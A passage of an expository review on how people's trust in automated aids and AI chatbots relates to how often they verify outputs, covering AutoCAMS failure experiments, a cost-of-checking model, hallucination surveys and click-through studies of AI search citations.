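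## What happens to checking after the system fails?

A correlation can't show whether low trust makes people check or whether checking turns up errors that lower trust. An experimenter can avoid this problem by making an aid fail at a chosen moment and then tracking both trust ratings and checks. Dietrich Manzey's group did this with AutoCAMS, the simulated life support system.

### A warning or a wrong diagnosis

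In research published in 2006 and 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey warned all of their trainees that a diagnostic aid might fail, and also had the aid give some of them wrong diagnoses during practice. They reported that in the test that followed, trainees who had met wrong diagnoses cross-checked the aid more thoroughly than those who had only heard the warning.

The evidence on commission errors, in which someone follows wrong advice, is less direct. According to Manzey and colleagues, 21% of participants in the 2008 study followed a wrong diagnosis during the test. They had generally accepted diagnoses without verifying them properly, and this tendency was stronger among those who had never seen the aid fail.

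Experiencing a failure increased checking, and people who checked more made fewer errors. But the study had only 24 participants, so 21% is five people. If the two groups were the same size, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as four errors to one about a third of the time. A study this small could hardly show that the training itself prevented errors.

Trainees who had encountered wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully, but when the aid reported no fault, they looked at the readings no more often than other trainees did.

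### What a missed alarm teaches

In their experiment with 23 students, Bahner and colleagues used the opposite kind of failure. For about half of the students, the aid did not report two of the ten faults in training. To make sure these students noticed, the experimenters had them write down every fault and gave them feedback after each 20-minute unit. The other students got the same warning that the aid could fail, but for them it reported all ten faults.

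The test lasted 100 minutes and had 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to respond before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had met missed faults in training. When the aid missed the thirteenth fault, the figures were 22% for the warned students and 18% for the others. The warned students had apparently learned from a single miss what the others learned in training.

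The aid misdiagnosed the last fault. By then, one group had experienced four missed faults, including two in training, and the other had experienced two. Even so, the students who followed the wrong diagnosis were split almost equally between the two groups. This fits the pattern in their clicks, since the missed faults in training had made students click more before an alarm but not after one.

This seems to conflict with Muir and Moray's finding that distrust spreads between functions of the same component, because the alarm and the diagnosis came from the same aid. But Muir and Moray asked operators to rate their trust, whereas Bahner and colleagues measured clicks and errors. A student could have trusted the whole aid less and still changed only the kind of checking that would have caught the failure they had seen. Whether the missed faults appear to have lowered trust therefore depends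 on which clicks a researcher counts.

Treating a missed alarm mainly as evidence about alarms is reasonable, but it is risky when alarms and diagnoses depend on the same faulty sensor. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function an operator relies on. A later experiment with 45 people supports this recommendation. Participants trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process control task and took a three-hour test a week later. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very prone to automation bias when it misdiagnosed a fault. Trust also differed between the groups after training, but these differences disappeared during the test.

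### Trust recovers but checking stays high

In the experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues tracked both trust and checking across four groups of 22. The aid misdiagnosed the first fault for two of the groups. It then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The experimenters told all the students to expect five half-hour blocks so that they couldn't guess when the session would actually end.

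This is how many students in each group followed the final wrong diagnosis:

| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | No earlier failure | Wrong diagnosis at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Altogether, about 20% of the students who had not experienced an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had. The difference is statistically significant, though it is based on only 11 errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. These results fit the conclusion about instructions well, since every student had been told to cross-check. Experiencing a failure reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them.

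Manzey and colleagues analyzed trust and checking in the two groups that worked for the full two hours. Both groups started with fairly high trust. Among students who had no early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, then fell sharply after the final wrong diagnosis to slightly below its starting level.

Students who experienced the early failure lost trust immediately, and their ratings were still clearly lower after five correct diagnoses. The ratings recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the other group's level. The second failure lowered them again, but by less than the first. Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one. This number is approximate because the last rating before the second failure came after 15 correct diagnoses.

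Checking, by contrast, did not change significantly in either group over the two hours. Students who experienced an early system failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92.0%. The gap is small in absolute terms. If a diagnosis takes three readings on average, then over 20 diagnoses the first group would have skipped one or two of the 60 readings, and the others about five.

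The two groups also took about the same time to decide on a diagnosis, so measuring checking by decision time alone would have shown no effect of the early failure.

The group that trusted the aid less checked it more, as the inverse reading predicts. But as each group's trust rose, its checking did not detectably fall. Clicks alone would suggest that the students who met an early failure never regained their trust, but their ratings show that they regained much of it. Manzey and colleagues conclude that failure has a more lasting effect on behavior than on trust.

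If that is right, people who report the same trust in a system may check it different amounts, depending on whether they have seen it fail. Two operators may both rate their trust in an aid at eight out of ten, but the one who has seen it fail will check more of the readings. A researcher who estimated trust from checking, based on data from people who had never seen a failure, would underestimate the trust of people who had.

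The flat line calls for caution because, with 22 students in a group, a decline of one reading in 60 could easily go undetected. There is also no measure of how these students checked before the early failure, because the failure came with the first fault of the session. The claim that it increased their checking therefore depends on a comparison with the other group, which is fair because Manzey and colleagues assigned students to groups at random.

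### Why one failure outweighs many successes

Manzey and colleagues describe two feedback loops that run at the same time. In one, correct advice raises trust, and the operator puts less effort into checking. If nothing bad happens, which is likely with a reliable aid, the operator learns that the effort was unnecessary and cuts it further. They compare this to Lüdtke and Möbus's concept of "learned carelessness". The other loop starts when the aid fails, which lowers trust and leads the operator to check more. Manzey and colleagues expected this second loop to be much stronger.

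The trust ratings fit both loops, but the checking data support only the loop that starts with failure. If students had been learning carelessness, they should have opened fewer of the necessary readings as correct diagnoses accumulated, but they didn't. The final wrong diagnosis should also have misled more students after 20 correct ones than after five. Among students with no earlier failure, it misled half as many, although the length of the good run had no significant effect overall. The closest result to carelessness came from the group's experiment with 56 students, who gradually opened fewer of the relevant readings but kept opening the necessary ones.

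Two hours may be too short. Manzey and colleagues point out that these effects usually develop over months and years in real workplaces. Their students had also just been through hours of training and knew they were in an experiment, both of which could have made them more careful.

People who lose trust quickly after a failure and regain it slowly may be weighing the evidence correctly rather than overreacting. The office worker from the earlier example thinks there is a 90% chance that a new chatbot is a good tool, wrong 1% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is a bad one, wrong 25% of the time. A correct answer is only weak evidence that the tool is good, because a good tool gives one 99% of the time and a bad tool 75% of the time. A wrong answer is much stronger evidence that the tool is bad, because a bad tool is 25 times as likely as a good one to give it. By Bayes' rule, it takes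 12 correct answers to cancel out one wrong one.

The same example can explain how trust recovers while checking stays level. Suppose the worker learns from a client that one of the chatbot's figures was wrong, and after that checks a figure whenever the chance of error seems to be above 5%:

| What the worker has seen | Estimated chance of error | Checks the next figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 3.4% | No |
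| One wrong figure | 19% | Yes |
| Then 5 correct figures | 11% | Yes |
| Then 9 correct figures | 5.5% | Yes |
| Then 10 correct figures | 4.5% | No |

A trust rating would rise after each correct figure, but the log would show ten checks in a row and then none. Someone who read the log only during those ten checks would not see that the worker's trust was rising.

The students in the AutoCAMS experiment may also have kept checking because they still thought the risk was high enough to justify it, even as their trust recovered. Or the failure may have made checking a habit that no longer depended on what they thought of the aid. They would eventually have checked less if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is, and twenty diagnoses were apparently too few to tell which.

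A failure can increase checking only if the operator finds out about it. In AutoCAMS, this was almost certain to happen because the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair order. Even a student who had accepted the diagnosis without checking it soon discovered that it was wrong. In the missed-alarm experiment, the experimenters told participants about failures during training. Chatbot users usually get no such warning when a statement is false.

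### After a chatbot gets something wrong

Someone who notices a false statement from a chatbot might check all its answers more, check only answers like the one that was wrong, or stop using the chatbot. There is much less evidence about chatbot users than about control-room operators, and most of it comes from what people say they do.

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT's "hallucinations", or false answers that sound plausible. Of the 187 who used such tools, about two-thirds had encountered a hallucination. Asked how this had affected their trust, 49% said not at all, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. 38% said they always verified the chatbot's answers, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did.

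These figures don't show that hallucinations made anyone check more, because Ryser and colleagues asked only once and have no record of how people checked beforehand. Some respondents did describe a change, including one who had once believed, almost naively, that the chatbot would probably answer everything correctly. Those whose trust didn't change may have dismissed the error, or may have expected errors all along. The second explanation is quite likely for many of them, since 82% already knew that chatbots hallucinate, and a few said they had been skeptical from the beginning.

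Some of the people who reported a large loss of trust seem to have lost it during the survey, which included an example of a hallucination. One wrote that it made them doubt every answer AI had ever given them. In AutoCAMS, by contrast, a general warning had much less effect than a failure the students experienced themselves. A specific example may be more persuasive than a general warning, even when the error happened to somebody else. However, the survey recorded only how these people felt when they read the example, and nobody followed up to see whether they checked more afterward.

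Most of the selective checkers did not describe rechecking answers that resembled an earlier mistake. A quarter of respondents said their checking depended on the consequences of an error, so they might verify an answer for a university essay but not for a trivia question. Others checked when an answer seemed odd. This catches obvious errors but is a weak defense against hallucinations, which are a problem because they look plausible.

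Some respondents also gave inconsistent accounts of their own checking, saying both that they always verified the chatbot's output and that they accepted its summaries uncritically. They may not think of a summary as something that can be false.

Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, recorded what 22 participants did when given an article full of statistics and a browser extension with four tools for testing the article's claims against the underlying data. Two tools used AI: a chatbot and an automatic checker that gave a verdict on each claim. The other two let participants look through the data table or draw their own charts.

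One participant relied on the AI tools at first. After the automatic checker got a verdict wrong, the participant didn't use it again for the rest of the session and turned mainly to charts. Nguyen-Truong and colleagues describe this as a permanent collapse of trust, but no session lasted much more than half an hour, so we can't know whether the participant would have gone back to the checker the next day.

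Other participants were more selective, often accepting the checker's written conclusions but disregarding its charts, which were frequently broken or wrongly scaled. The students in AutoCAMS likewise treated the alarm and the diagnosis separately. In both cases, people seem to have judged one function of a tool without applying that judgment to the rest.

The checker's more serious errors, however, were harder to spot than a broken chart. It agreed with the researchers on 44 of the 45 claims they considered true, but on only 12 of the 29 they considered misleading, and it marked most of the other 17 as verified. The best response to its failures would have been to recheck the claims it had approved, especially any that drew a causal conclusion from a simple average.

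Comparing two tools can reveal a failure without showing which tool failed. One participant asked why the automatic checker and the chatbot had calculated different correlations. At least one of them had to be wrong. A disagreement like this is a little like the red alarm in AutoCAMS, but people see it only if they consult both tools, and it doesn't occur when both make the same mistake.

Giving up ChatGPT altogether was uncommon in the survey. A few people said they now relied on it less, including one who had gone back to ordinary Google searches. Another had become a bit suspicious but used it as much as before. The survey may well undercount people who quit, since they have little reason to answer questions about chatbots.

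These reactions leave very different traces in a log. Suppose three people each ask a chatbot 100 questions a month and check 20 of the answers. Then each of them catches it inventing a source. The numbers here are made up, but the reactions are the three described above:

| Reaction | Questions the next month | Answers checked | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks more of everything | 100 | 50 | 50% |
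| Checks only answers that cite a source | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| Mostly stops using it | 10 | 5 | 50% |

All three trust the chatbot less than they did, but two of them would appear to trust it more if fewer checks meant more trust. Dividing the number of checks by the number of questions corrects this for the person who has mostly stopped using the chatbot, but not for the person who now checks only cited sources, where the error was. This share can't be calculated for someone who quits completely, because they ask no questions.

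Users who quit also distort the change in the average checking rate. Suppose a chatbot has 50 wary users who check 60% of its answers and 50 trusting users who check 10%, and every user asks the same number of questions. The average is 35%. After a widely reported error, 40 of the wary users leave, the other ten start checking 80% of answers, and the trusting users start checking 15%. The average falls to about 26%, even though every remaining user checks more than before.

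## How far does the cost of checking distort the measure?

People may check a system more or less often because checking has become easier or harder, even if the system works perfectly and nobody stops using it. For example, a new link to the source can cut the time a check takes from ten minutes to two seconds. If people then check more often, a researcher who treats checking as a sign of distrust would conclude that the link had made them trust the system less.

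### What a skipped check reveals

Under the rule for a single output, a person checks when the perceived chance of error (p), times the chance of catching it (d), times the loss it would cause (L), is greater than the cost of the check (c). If the person skips the check, a researcher can conclude only that:

p ≤ c / (d × L)

Suppose an undetected error costs 100 and a check catches 90% of errors. Someone who skips a check costing 0.1 must think the chance of error is no more than about 0.11%. If the check costs 3, skipping it shows only that they put the chance at no more than about 3.3%, a limit 30 times looser. They might trust the system almost completely or expect one wrong answer in every 31.

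When someone does make a check, that sets a minimum for how likely they think an error is. For the low-cost check the minimum is only 0.11%, which nearly anyone with slight doubts would exceed. Skipping a low-cost check is therefore good evidence of trust, and making a high-cost one is good evidence of doubt, but the opposite choices are weak evidence. If two colleagues both think a tool is wrong 1% of the time, and a check costs one of them 0.1 and the other 3, the first will check and the second won't.

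These limits depend on several assumptions:

- The person follows the rule at least roughly, rather than checking out of habit or because an employer requires it.
- The values of c, d and L are the ones the person has in mind, which may not be the researcher's.
- The person isn't willing to pay extra just to avoid a risk.
- The check teaches them nothing useful about later outputs.
- They know the check exists and are free to make it.

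Cost can also hide changes in trust. Suppose 100 people use the same tool. Twenty of them think it is wrong 0.05% of the time, 30 think 0.5%, 30 think 2% and 20 think 5%. Then good news about the tool leads everyone to halve their estimate. With L and d as before, this is how many would check:

| Cost of a check | Worth making if p is above | People who check before the news | People who check after it |
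|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 50 | 20 |
| 3 | 3.3% | 20 | 0 |

Before the news, raising the cost of a check from 0.1 to 3 cuts the number of people who check from 80 to 20, although nobody has changed their opinion of the tool. The news has no effect on checking when a check costs 0.1, but it reduces checking by more than half when a check costs 1. A researcher who tested only at the lowest cost would report that the news had not affected trust.

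### Harder faults in the spacecraft task

In their 2012 experiment with 56 students, Manzey and colleagues expected people to check less when a check took more effort. They could test this because diagnoses of some simulated faults were harder to confirm than others. Students who had an aid completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when a check took two readings, 93.1% when it took three or four, and 91.1% when it took two readings and two interventions in the system.

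The aid diagnosed all of these faults correctly, so its record can't explain the difference. If anything, students might have expected it to do worse on complicated faults, which would have been a reason to check those more.

The drop of 6.5 percentage points means that students skipped nearly four times as many of the necessary steps on the hardest faults as on the easiest. It is also slightly larger than the 5.4-point gap between students who had and had not seen the aid fail early in the group's two-hour experiment. The comparison is rough because the experiments differed in other ways, but the difficulty of a check seems to have mattered about as much as having seen the aid fail.

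Effort may not fully explain the skipped steps. An intervention counted only if the student performed it correctly, so some of the missing steps on the hardest faults could be mistakes. The group with the most automated aid skipped the most steps on these faults, and most of its students opened the readings but left out the interventions. These students never had to operate the controls after ordering a repair, and Manzey and colleagues suggest that the habit of not using the controls carried over to their checks.

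### Alarms and the value of time

In the second of the four chemical-plant experiments that Manzey and colleagues published in 2014, participants took about eight seconds to check an alarm against the raw data, which were always accurate. During that time, they couldn't work on their other task, the orders for chemicals.

The scoring system can be used to estimate how many points participants gave up by checking. They gained two points for a right decision about a container and lost two for a wrong one, so an error left them four points worse off than a right decision. A correct order earned 1.5 points. In the first experiment, where nobody could check, participants whose alarms were correct half the time or less sent about 75 orders in a 13-minute block. At that pace, eight seconds spent checking meant giving up about 1.2 points, so a check was worthwhile only if the risk of a wrong decision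 without it was above about 29%.

When only 10% of alarms were correct, most participants still checked almost every one, though they would have been right nine times out of ten by ignoring them all. Each check may have lost them less than 1.2 points, since participants who could check sent only about 14 fewer orders per block. That is a loss of 21 points over perhaps 40 or 50 checks, or about half a point each, which would lower the threshold to about one in eight. Even then, the checks weren't worth making. The loss per check is uncertain by a factor of two, even though the experiment set explicit point values.

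The participants may have used a different L from the scoring system's. When 90% of alarms were correct, they usually followed them and accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container. They seem to have considered it worse to let a bad container through, although both mistakes lost them the same number of points.

In the third experiment, participants had to check pressure as well as temperature, which lengthened a check to about 14 seconds. They checked somewhat less, but the overall pattern hardly changed. The fourth experiment returned to the simple check used in the second but added another task, exchanging coolant between tanks, which reduced checking much more. With an equally reliable alarm system (93% of green lights correct), participants checked about 40% of green lights when they had two tasks but only about 9% when they had three.

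The extra task also changed how people responded to alarms. They now ignored most alarms when 10% were correct and complied with most when 70% were correct. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people with a high workload had started to trust the system more. But the experiments recorded responses, not trust ratings, and ignoring more alarms doesn't indicate more trust in them. Anyone short of time would have good reason to stop checking alarms and respond according to how often they are correct.

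Participants may have missed some of the ignored alarms without deciding to ignore them. They had five seconds to respond before a container passed, and with three tasks they may have been too late. The comparison is also between experiments with different participants, not between randomly assigned groups.

Costs don't always affect reliance as the rule predicts. In another experiment, 16 older and 16 younger adults did a counting task with an imperfect decision aid while researchers varied the costs of errors and verification. Participants relied on the aid less when errors cost more, as expected, but they relied on it more when verification cost less, the opposite of the prediction. Older adults also adjusted less to changes in cost than younger adults, so age differences in how often people check could reflect different responses to costs.

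### Mazes and AI advice

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI system's answers against the benefits. Other researchers have often blamed cognitive bias or misplaced trust when people accept wrong answers. The paper tests its argument in five studies with 731 people. Most of the studies measured overreliance, the share of the AI system's wrong answers that people accepted.

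Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. The researchers tried to keep trust constant by giving the system no human-like traits, not stating its accuracy and giving no feedback after the training phase. They then varied the work involved:

- **Larger mazes.** Without an explanation, people accepted more wrong answers in mazes of 25 by 25 squares than in mazes of 10 by 10. Highlighting the system's proposed path made no clear difference in either, but it reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50, where solving the maze alone took the most effort.
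- **Harder explanations.** When the system described its path as a written list of directions, people accepted more wrong answers than when it highlighted the path. The list seemed to be no better than having no explanation.
- **More obvious errors.** A wrong path always crossed a wall. When the part beyond the wall was blue, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.
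- **Larger rewards.** People accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

Overreliance therefore changed a great deal while the system's accuracy stayed the same. But people can check a wrong answer and still accept it, since they may trace the whole path and overlook the point where it crosses a wall. Larger mazes and written directions make this more likely, so they probably reduced the chance of catching an error (d) as well as raising the cost (c). People who had just struggled with a large maze alone may also have thought the AI system more capable. The reward study avoids most of these problems because only the payment changed, but it shows a response to the stakes rather than to the cost of checking.

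*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation helps people make decisions only insofar as it lets them verify the answer. A highlighted path through a maze does this well, because people can confirm the route just by tracing it, while finding one themselves can take a long search. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are hard to find but quick to confirm.

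Most AI explanations are less useful for checking. A system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend might list the factors that most influenced its prediction, such as age, but nobody can tell from the list whether the prediction is right.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, people working with AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The other 24 explanations did not allow verification. In three of those cases, people and AI together also did better than either alone, but they did as well without the explanation. The pattern is clear, although five cases are not many, and Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations were verifiable.

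If they are right, a skipped check may reveal nothing about trust in many of the tasks that AI researchers study. Suppose a check costs 3 and an error costs 100, but reading the explanation would catch only 2% of errors. Then a skipped check shows only that p, the person's estimate of the chance of an error, is no more than 150%, which is true of any probability. A person who ignores such an explanation may trust the prediction completely, or may think it worthless but see no way to check it.

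Even a good explanation may let people check only part of an answer. If a highlighted path in a maze crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but another path might still lead to the same exit. They would have to keep searching to be sure the exit was wrong.

### Checks that programmers choose

Outside experiments, people can often choose between checks that take very different amounts of time and effort. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analyzed 527 written accounts by researchers, most of them at American universities, who had used AI tools for programming. In 52.8% of the accounts, the researcher described running the code. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% review by another person.

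This roughly fits the idea that people check less when checking takes more effort. Running the code takes little extra effort because researchers have to run it anyway to get a result. To write a useful automated test, they need to know what the result should be, and scientists exploring new data often don't know that. But the survey did not vary the effort any check required, and many scientists rarely wrote automated tests before AI tools arrived. O'Brien and colleagues also counted phrases such as "I tested it" as running the code unless the account clearly described formal tests, so they may have missed some formal tests.

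The survey also found that less experienced programmers were more confident in the tool than in themselves, while experienced programmers were more confident in themselves. Both groups described much the same ways of checking, so a researcher could not tell from a record of which checks they made which group trusted the tool more.

### When checking is unusually hard

A sighted person can check an AI description of a photograph at a glance. A blind person may have to take another photograph, try a different app or ask someone who can see. Asking someone takes time and may reduce the privacy and independence that make automated descriptions attractive.

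*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 11 blind people who used Be My AI, an app that describes photographs and answers questions about them, first in a laboratory and then for ten days in daily life. The researchers analyzed 418 interactions, with a median of three turns and a maximum of 21. The app's replies were typically more than ten times as long as what participants had typed or said, so even a short follow-up question could mean listening to a long answer.

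Participants said they wanted ways to verify descriptions when the stakes were high, which is direct evidence that they were not leaving those descriptions unchecked out of complete trust. A log of their follow-up questions would be a poor substitute for asking them, because people also sent further messages when a photograph had missed the object, when an answer was unclear or when they were curious. Follow-up questions that were meant as checks went to the same system that might have made the mistake, which lowers the chance of catching an error.

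A shortage of good local sources can make errors both more likely and harder to check. An AI system trained on little material about a region may answer questions about it badly, and the person asking may have few other places to look. Suppose one user asks about a national tax rule that an official website explains. They put the chance of error at 1%, and a check costs 0.5. Another user asks about a local rule that is not online. They put the chance of error at 5%, but a check requires a trip to a government office and costs 6. With the same stakes and the same 90% chance of catching an error, checking is worthwhile for the first user if the chance of error is above about 0.6%, and for the second if it is above about 6.7%. The first user therefore checks and the second doesn't, despite thinking an error five times as likely.

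Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria about the extra work needed to make AI systems useful. They treat verification as a way of coping with poorly suited systems, and explicitly not as a proxy for trust. Among users who had problems with unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verified outputs, compared with 80.8% of other users. This fits the rule that people check more when they trust less, since those who expect more errors have more reason to check.

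The results for cost are less clear. About 43% of the respondents whom Oyemike and colleagues could classify had problems with infrastructure, such as expensive mobile data or unreliable connections. These problems should make it harder or more expensive to look things up, but they had little or no association with verification. This may be because so many respondents said they verified outputs that there was little room for a difference to appear. Expensive data also raises the cost of using the AI system itself, so people may save it for questions that matter enough to check.

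### Separating trust from cost

Researchers can measure how much of a difference in checking comes from the effort it takes by varying that effort while keeping the system's reliability the same. They could randomly assign a chatbot's users to one of two versions that give identical answers. One version would show the relevant passage beside each claim, and the other would make users open the source and find it. The quality of the answers could not then explain a difference in checking, but trust might still explain part of it. Fok and Weld cite experiments in which the mere presence of an explanation increased trust, in some cases regardless of its quality, and a passage beside each claim could do the same.

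Varying reliability at a fixed cost comes closer to measuring trust, but the result depends on the cost chosen. In the example with 100 users, halving everyone's estimate of the chance of error had no effect on checking at a cost of 0.1 and a large effect at a cost of 1. Researchers therefore need to try several costs at each level of reliability. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, studied the cost of cross-checking together with alarm systems that indicate how likely a problem is. Even when a design varies both factors, people who check a more reliable system less may just be responding sensibly to its record, whatever their attitude toward it.

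A more direct approach is to ask people how likely they think an error is before they can check. Two people who give the same estimate but check at different rates must differ in something else. In the alarm experiments, Manzey and colleagues had participants estimate how often the alarm system was right after a practice session, then told them the true figures. Everyone in a group had the same information about reliability, payments and checking procedure, but they still behaved very differently. In the second experiment, when 90% of alarms were correct, four or five of the 16 participants complied with nearly all alarms without checking. The others did so for between 23% and 82% of alarms and checked most or all of the rest.

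Opinions about the alarm system can hardly explain such a wide range. Some participants may have found checking more of a nuisance than others did, or minded mistakes more. A researcher who had seen only the log would probably have said that they differed in trust.

Asking people to estimate reliability has drawbacks too. The question may prompt them to check, and few people have a settled opinion about whether a chatbot is wrong 0.1% or 1% of the time, although that difference can decide whether a check is worthwhile. The estimate may also fail to capture trust. In another alarm experiment, people's estimates of reliability predicted how often they responded to alarms, but the researchers could not show that trust was the link between the two.

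Researchers can also measure what people would pay for a check. Under the rule, a check is worth p × d × L, so someone's highest price reveals p if d and L are known. Suppose a wrong answer would cost a participant $100, and the experimenter offers an effortless check that always reveals whether the answer is correct. A participant who would pay up to $3 puts the chance of error at 3%. To encourage an honest answer, the experimenter can ask for the participant's highest price, then draw a price at random and sell the check at that price only if it is lower than the one named. Naming a false maximum can't help the participant, who may then overpay for a check or miss one that was worth its price.

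The offer has to involve no effort because people will also pay to avoid work. In the last of their five studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much money 76 people thought the AI system's explanations were worth. People valued explanations more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to follow. This value is a good measure of how much effort an explanation saves, but someone could value an explanation highly without particularly doubting the system.

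Even the price people would pay for an effortless check may reflect more than the chance of error they perceive. Some people will pay extra to remove any risk of losing $100, and others will pay out of curiosity, so both would appear to distrust the system more than they do. The price is also a poor guide to how often the same people would check at work, where checking takes their own time and somebody else may bear the loss from an error.

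## What does clicking or ignoring an AI answer's sources show?

Most AI search tools put links to sources beside their answers, so people can often check a claim with a single click. If less checking means more trust, a company could estimate how much people trust its answers by measuring how rarely they click the links. Browsing records show very few clicks. But in a large survey, people who trusted AI answers reported clicking through to the sources more often than people who distrusted them did, the opposite of what the inverse measure predicts.

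### How often people open the sources

The best-known figure, from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, is that people clicked on a source cited in Google's AI summary in 1% of visits to search pages that had one. Pew, a US polling organization, had 900 American adults install an app that recorded every page they visited in March 2025. About 18% of their 68,879 different Google searches produced an AI summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

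The app recorded web addresses but not clicks, so Pew ran the same searches again in April, saved the first page of results, and looked at which address each person had visited next in March. If that address matched one of the first three links in the summary, Pew counted a click on a cited source.

This method could miss some clicks. Google may have cited different sources in March than in April. Most summaries cited three or more, so people might have opened a fourth or fifth source. It also wouldn't count someone who went to another page first and then came back to click the source. Some summaries that appeared in April may not have existed in March, which would have left people with no sources to click. But when a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew credited the click to the summary, which would make the figure too high.

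Even so, if Pew missed four out of every five clicks, people would still have opened a source in only 5% of visits. The bigger problem is that a missing click is hard to interpret. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, a later paper on the same data, points out that a phone may not display any sources until the user taps "Show more", so a missing click doesn't always mean that someone saw the links and decided not to check them.

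People seem to click sources more when they have to judge whether an answer is accurate, though still not often. Of the nine systems that Ouyang and Narechania gave to 12 students, ChatGPT had the highest hover and click rates, at about 22% and 12%. The students still rated their satisfaction with most systems above 4 out of 5. Ouyang and Narechania describe this as a potential "trust gap", in which people accept answers without checking them. But people can be satisfied with an answer without trusting it. Also, one of the questions was why leaves change color in the fall, and many students could judge that answer without opening a source.

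A much larger log comes from a newspaper's website. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analyzed an experiment with 37,561 readers of *The Washington Post* in October and November 2024. Some readers who searched the archive got ordinary results. Others also got an AI answer above the results, citing up to five articles. With AI answers, about 14% of searches led straight to a cited article. (This may be slightly too high, because an article counted as cited even if the reader opened it from the ordinary results.)

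These readers had come to a news site, presumably to read news, and every source was an article from the same newspaper. Their higher click rate is therefore not good evidence that they distrusted the newspaper's answers 14 times as much as Google users distrust Google's. As Lee and colleagues point out, readers may click to get more detail, to verify the answer or to fill a gap in it. Readers who don't click may be satisfied or may have lost interest.

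AI answers also replace some clicks that people made to find information rather than to check it. In an experiment that its researchers describe in ProMarket, over 1,000 people installed a browser extension in early 2026 that removed Google's AI summaries for a random part of the group. Agarwal (2026) reports that when a summary appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8% and searches without any click rose by 34.5%. Someone who now reads tomorrow's temperature in the summary instead of opening a weather site clicks less but doesn't check less, because they only opened the site to find the temperature.

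### When people rate the answers they check

None of these logs records how much people trusted each answer. Ding and colleagues recorded both trust and checks, to test the idea of trust as anti-monitoring. In March 2024 they had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. The answers came with no citations, one citation or five. Some people got citations to pages that a Google search had found for that answer, while others got random pages found for other people's questions. Each citation was shown as just a number, and the page's address appeared when the person moved the mouse over it. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

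Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increase trust even when they are random, but the evidence for random citations is weak. In their statistical model, citations added 0.39 points and making them random took away 0.27. The remaining gain of about 0.13 over an answer without citations is too small to distinguish from zero, given the uncertainty in both estimates. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, so the other differences are less certain than they look.

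In this experiment, a check was a mouse hover, which showed the source's address but not its contents. People checked 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers with citations. They tended to give lower ratings to the answers they checked, as the anti-monitoring theory predicts, but the relationship was weak. A rough calculation from the published model gives a correlation of about −0.1, so trust would account for about 1% of the variation in checks.

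As in *The Decision to Verify*, people rated the answers after they had the chance to check them, so an unconvincing source may have caused their doubt, rather than doubt leading them to check. Ding and colleagues found no significant change in how the same people rated the next three answers, even when the citation they had checked was random. An irrelevant source therefore doesn't seem to have put people off the chatbot in general, though it could still have lowered their rating of the answer it came with.

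The comparisons between randomly assigned groups avoid this problem of timing, and they give some evidence against the inverse measure. Of the 101 people shown five citations, 59 checked at least one, compared with 24 of the 96 people shown a single citation, yet the two groups trusted the answers about equally. People shown five citations have more to be curious about and are more likely to move the mouse over one by accident.

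People with random citations trusted the answers less than people with relevant ones, and they also checked them less, so their low rate of checking was not a sign of trust. They had to hover over a citation to discover that it was random. They may have looked once or twice, found that the addresses had nothing to do with their question, and stopped checking.

### Links that people trust without opening

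Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment in the spring of 2024. They showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Adding links to the answers raised trust by a small but statistically significant 0.09 points on a seven-point scale.

Li and Aral replaced one of the links in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one, which made no detectable difference to trust (estimate −0.02). Probably very few people opened the bad link, and even those who opened a link may have picked a good one. In the random condition of Ding and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, every citation was irrelevant, people could see this without clicking, and trust fell. Bad sources seem to matter when people can easily notice them. Otherwise, a link can make an answer look well supported even if nobody opens it.

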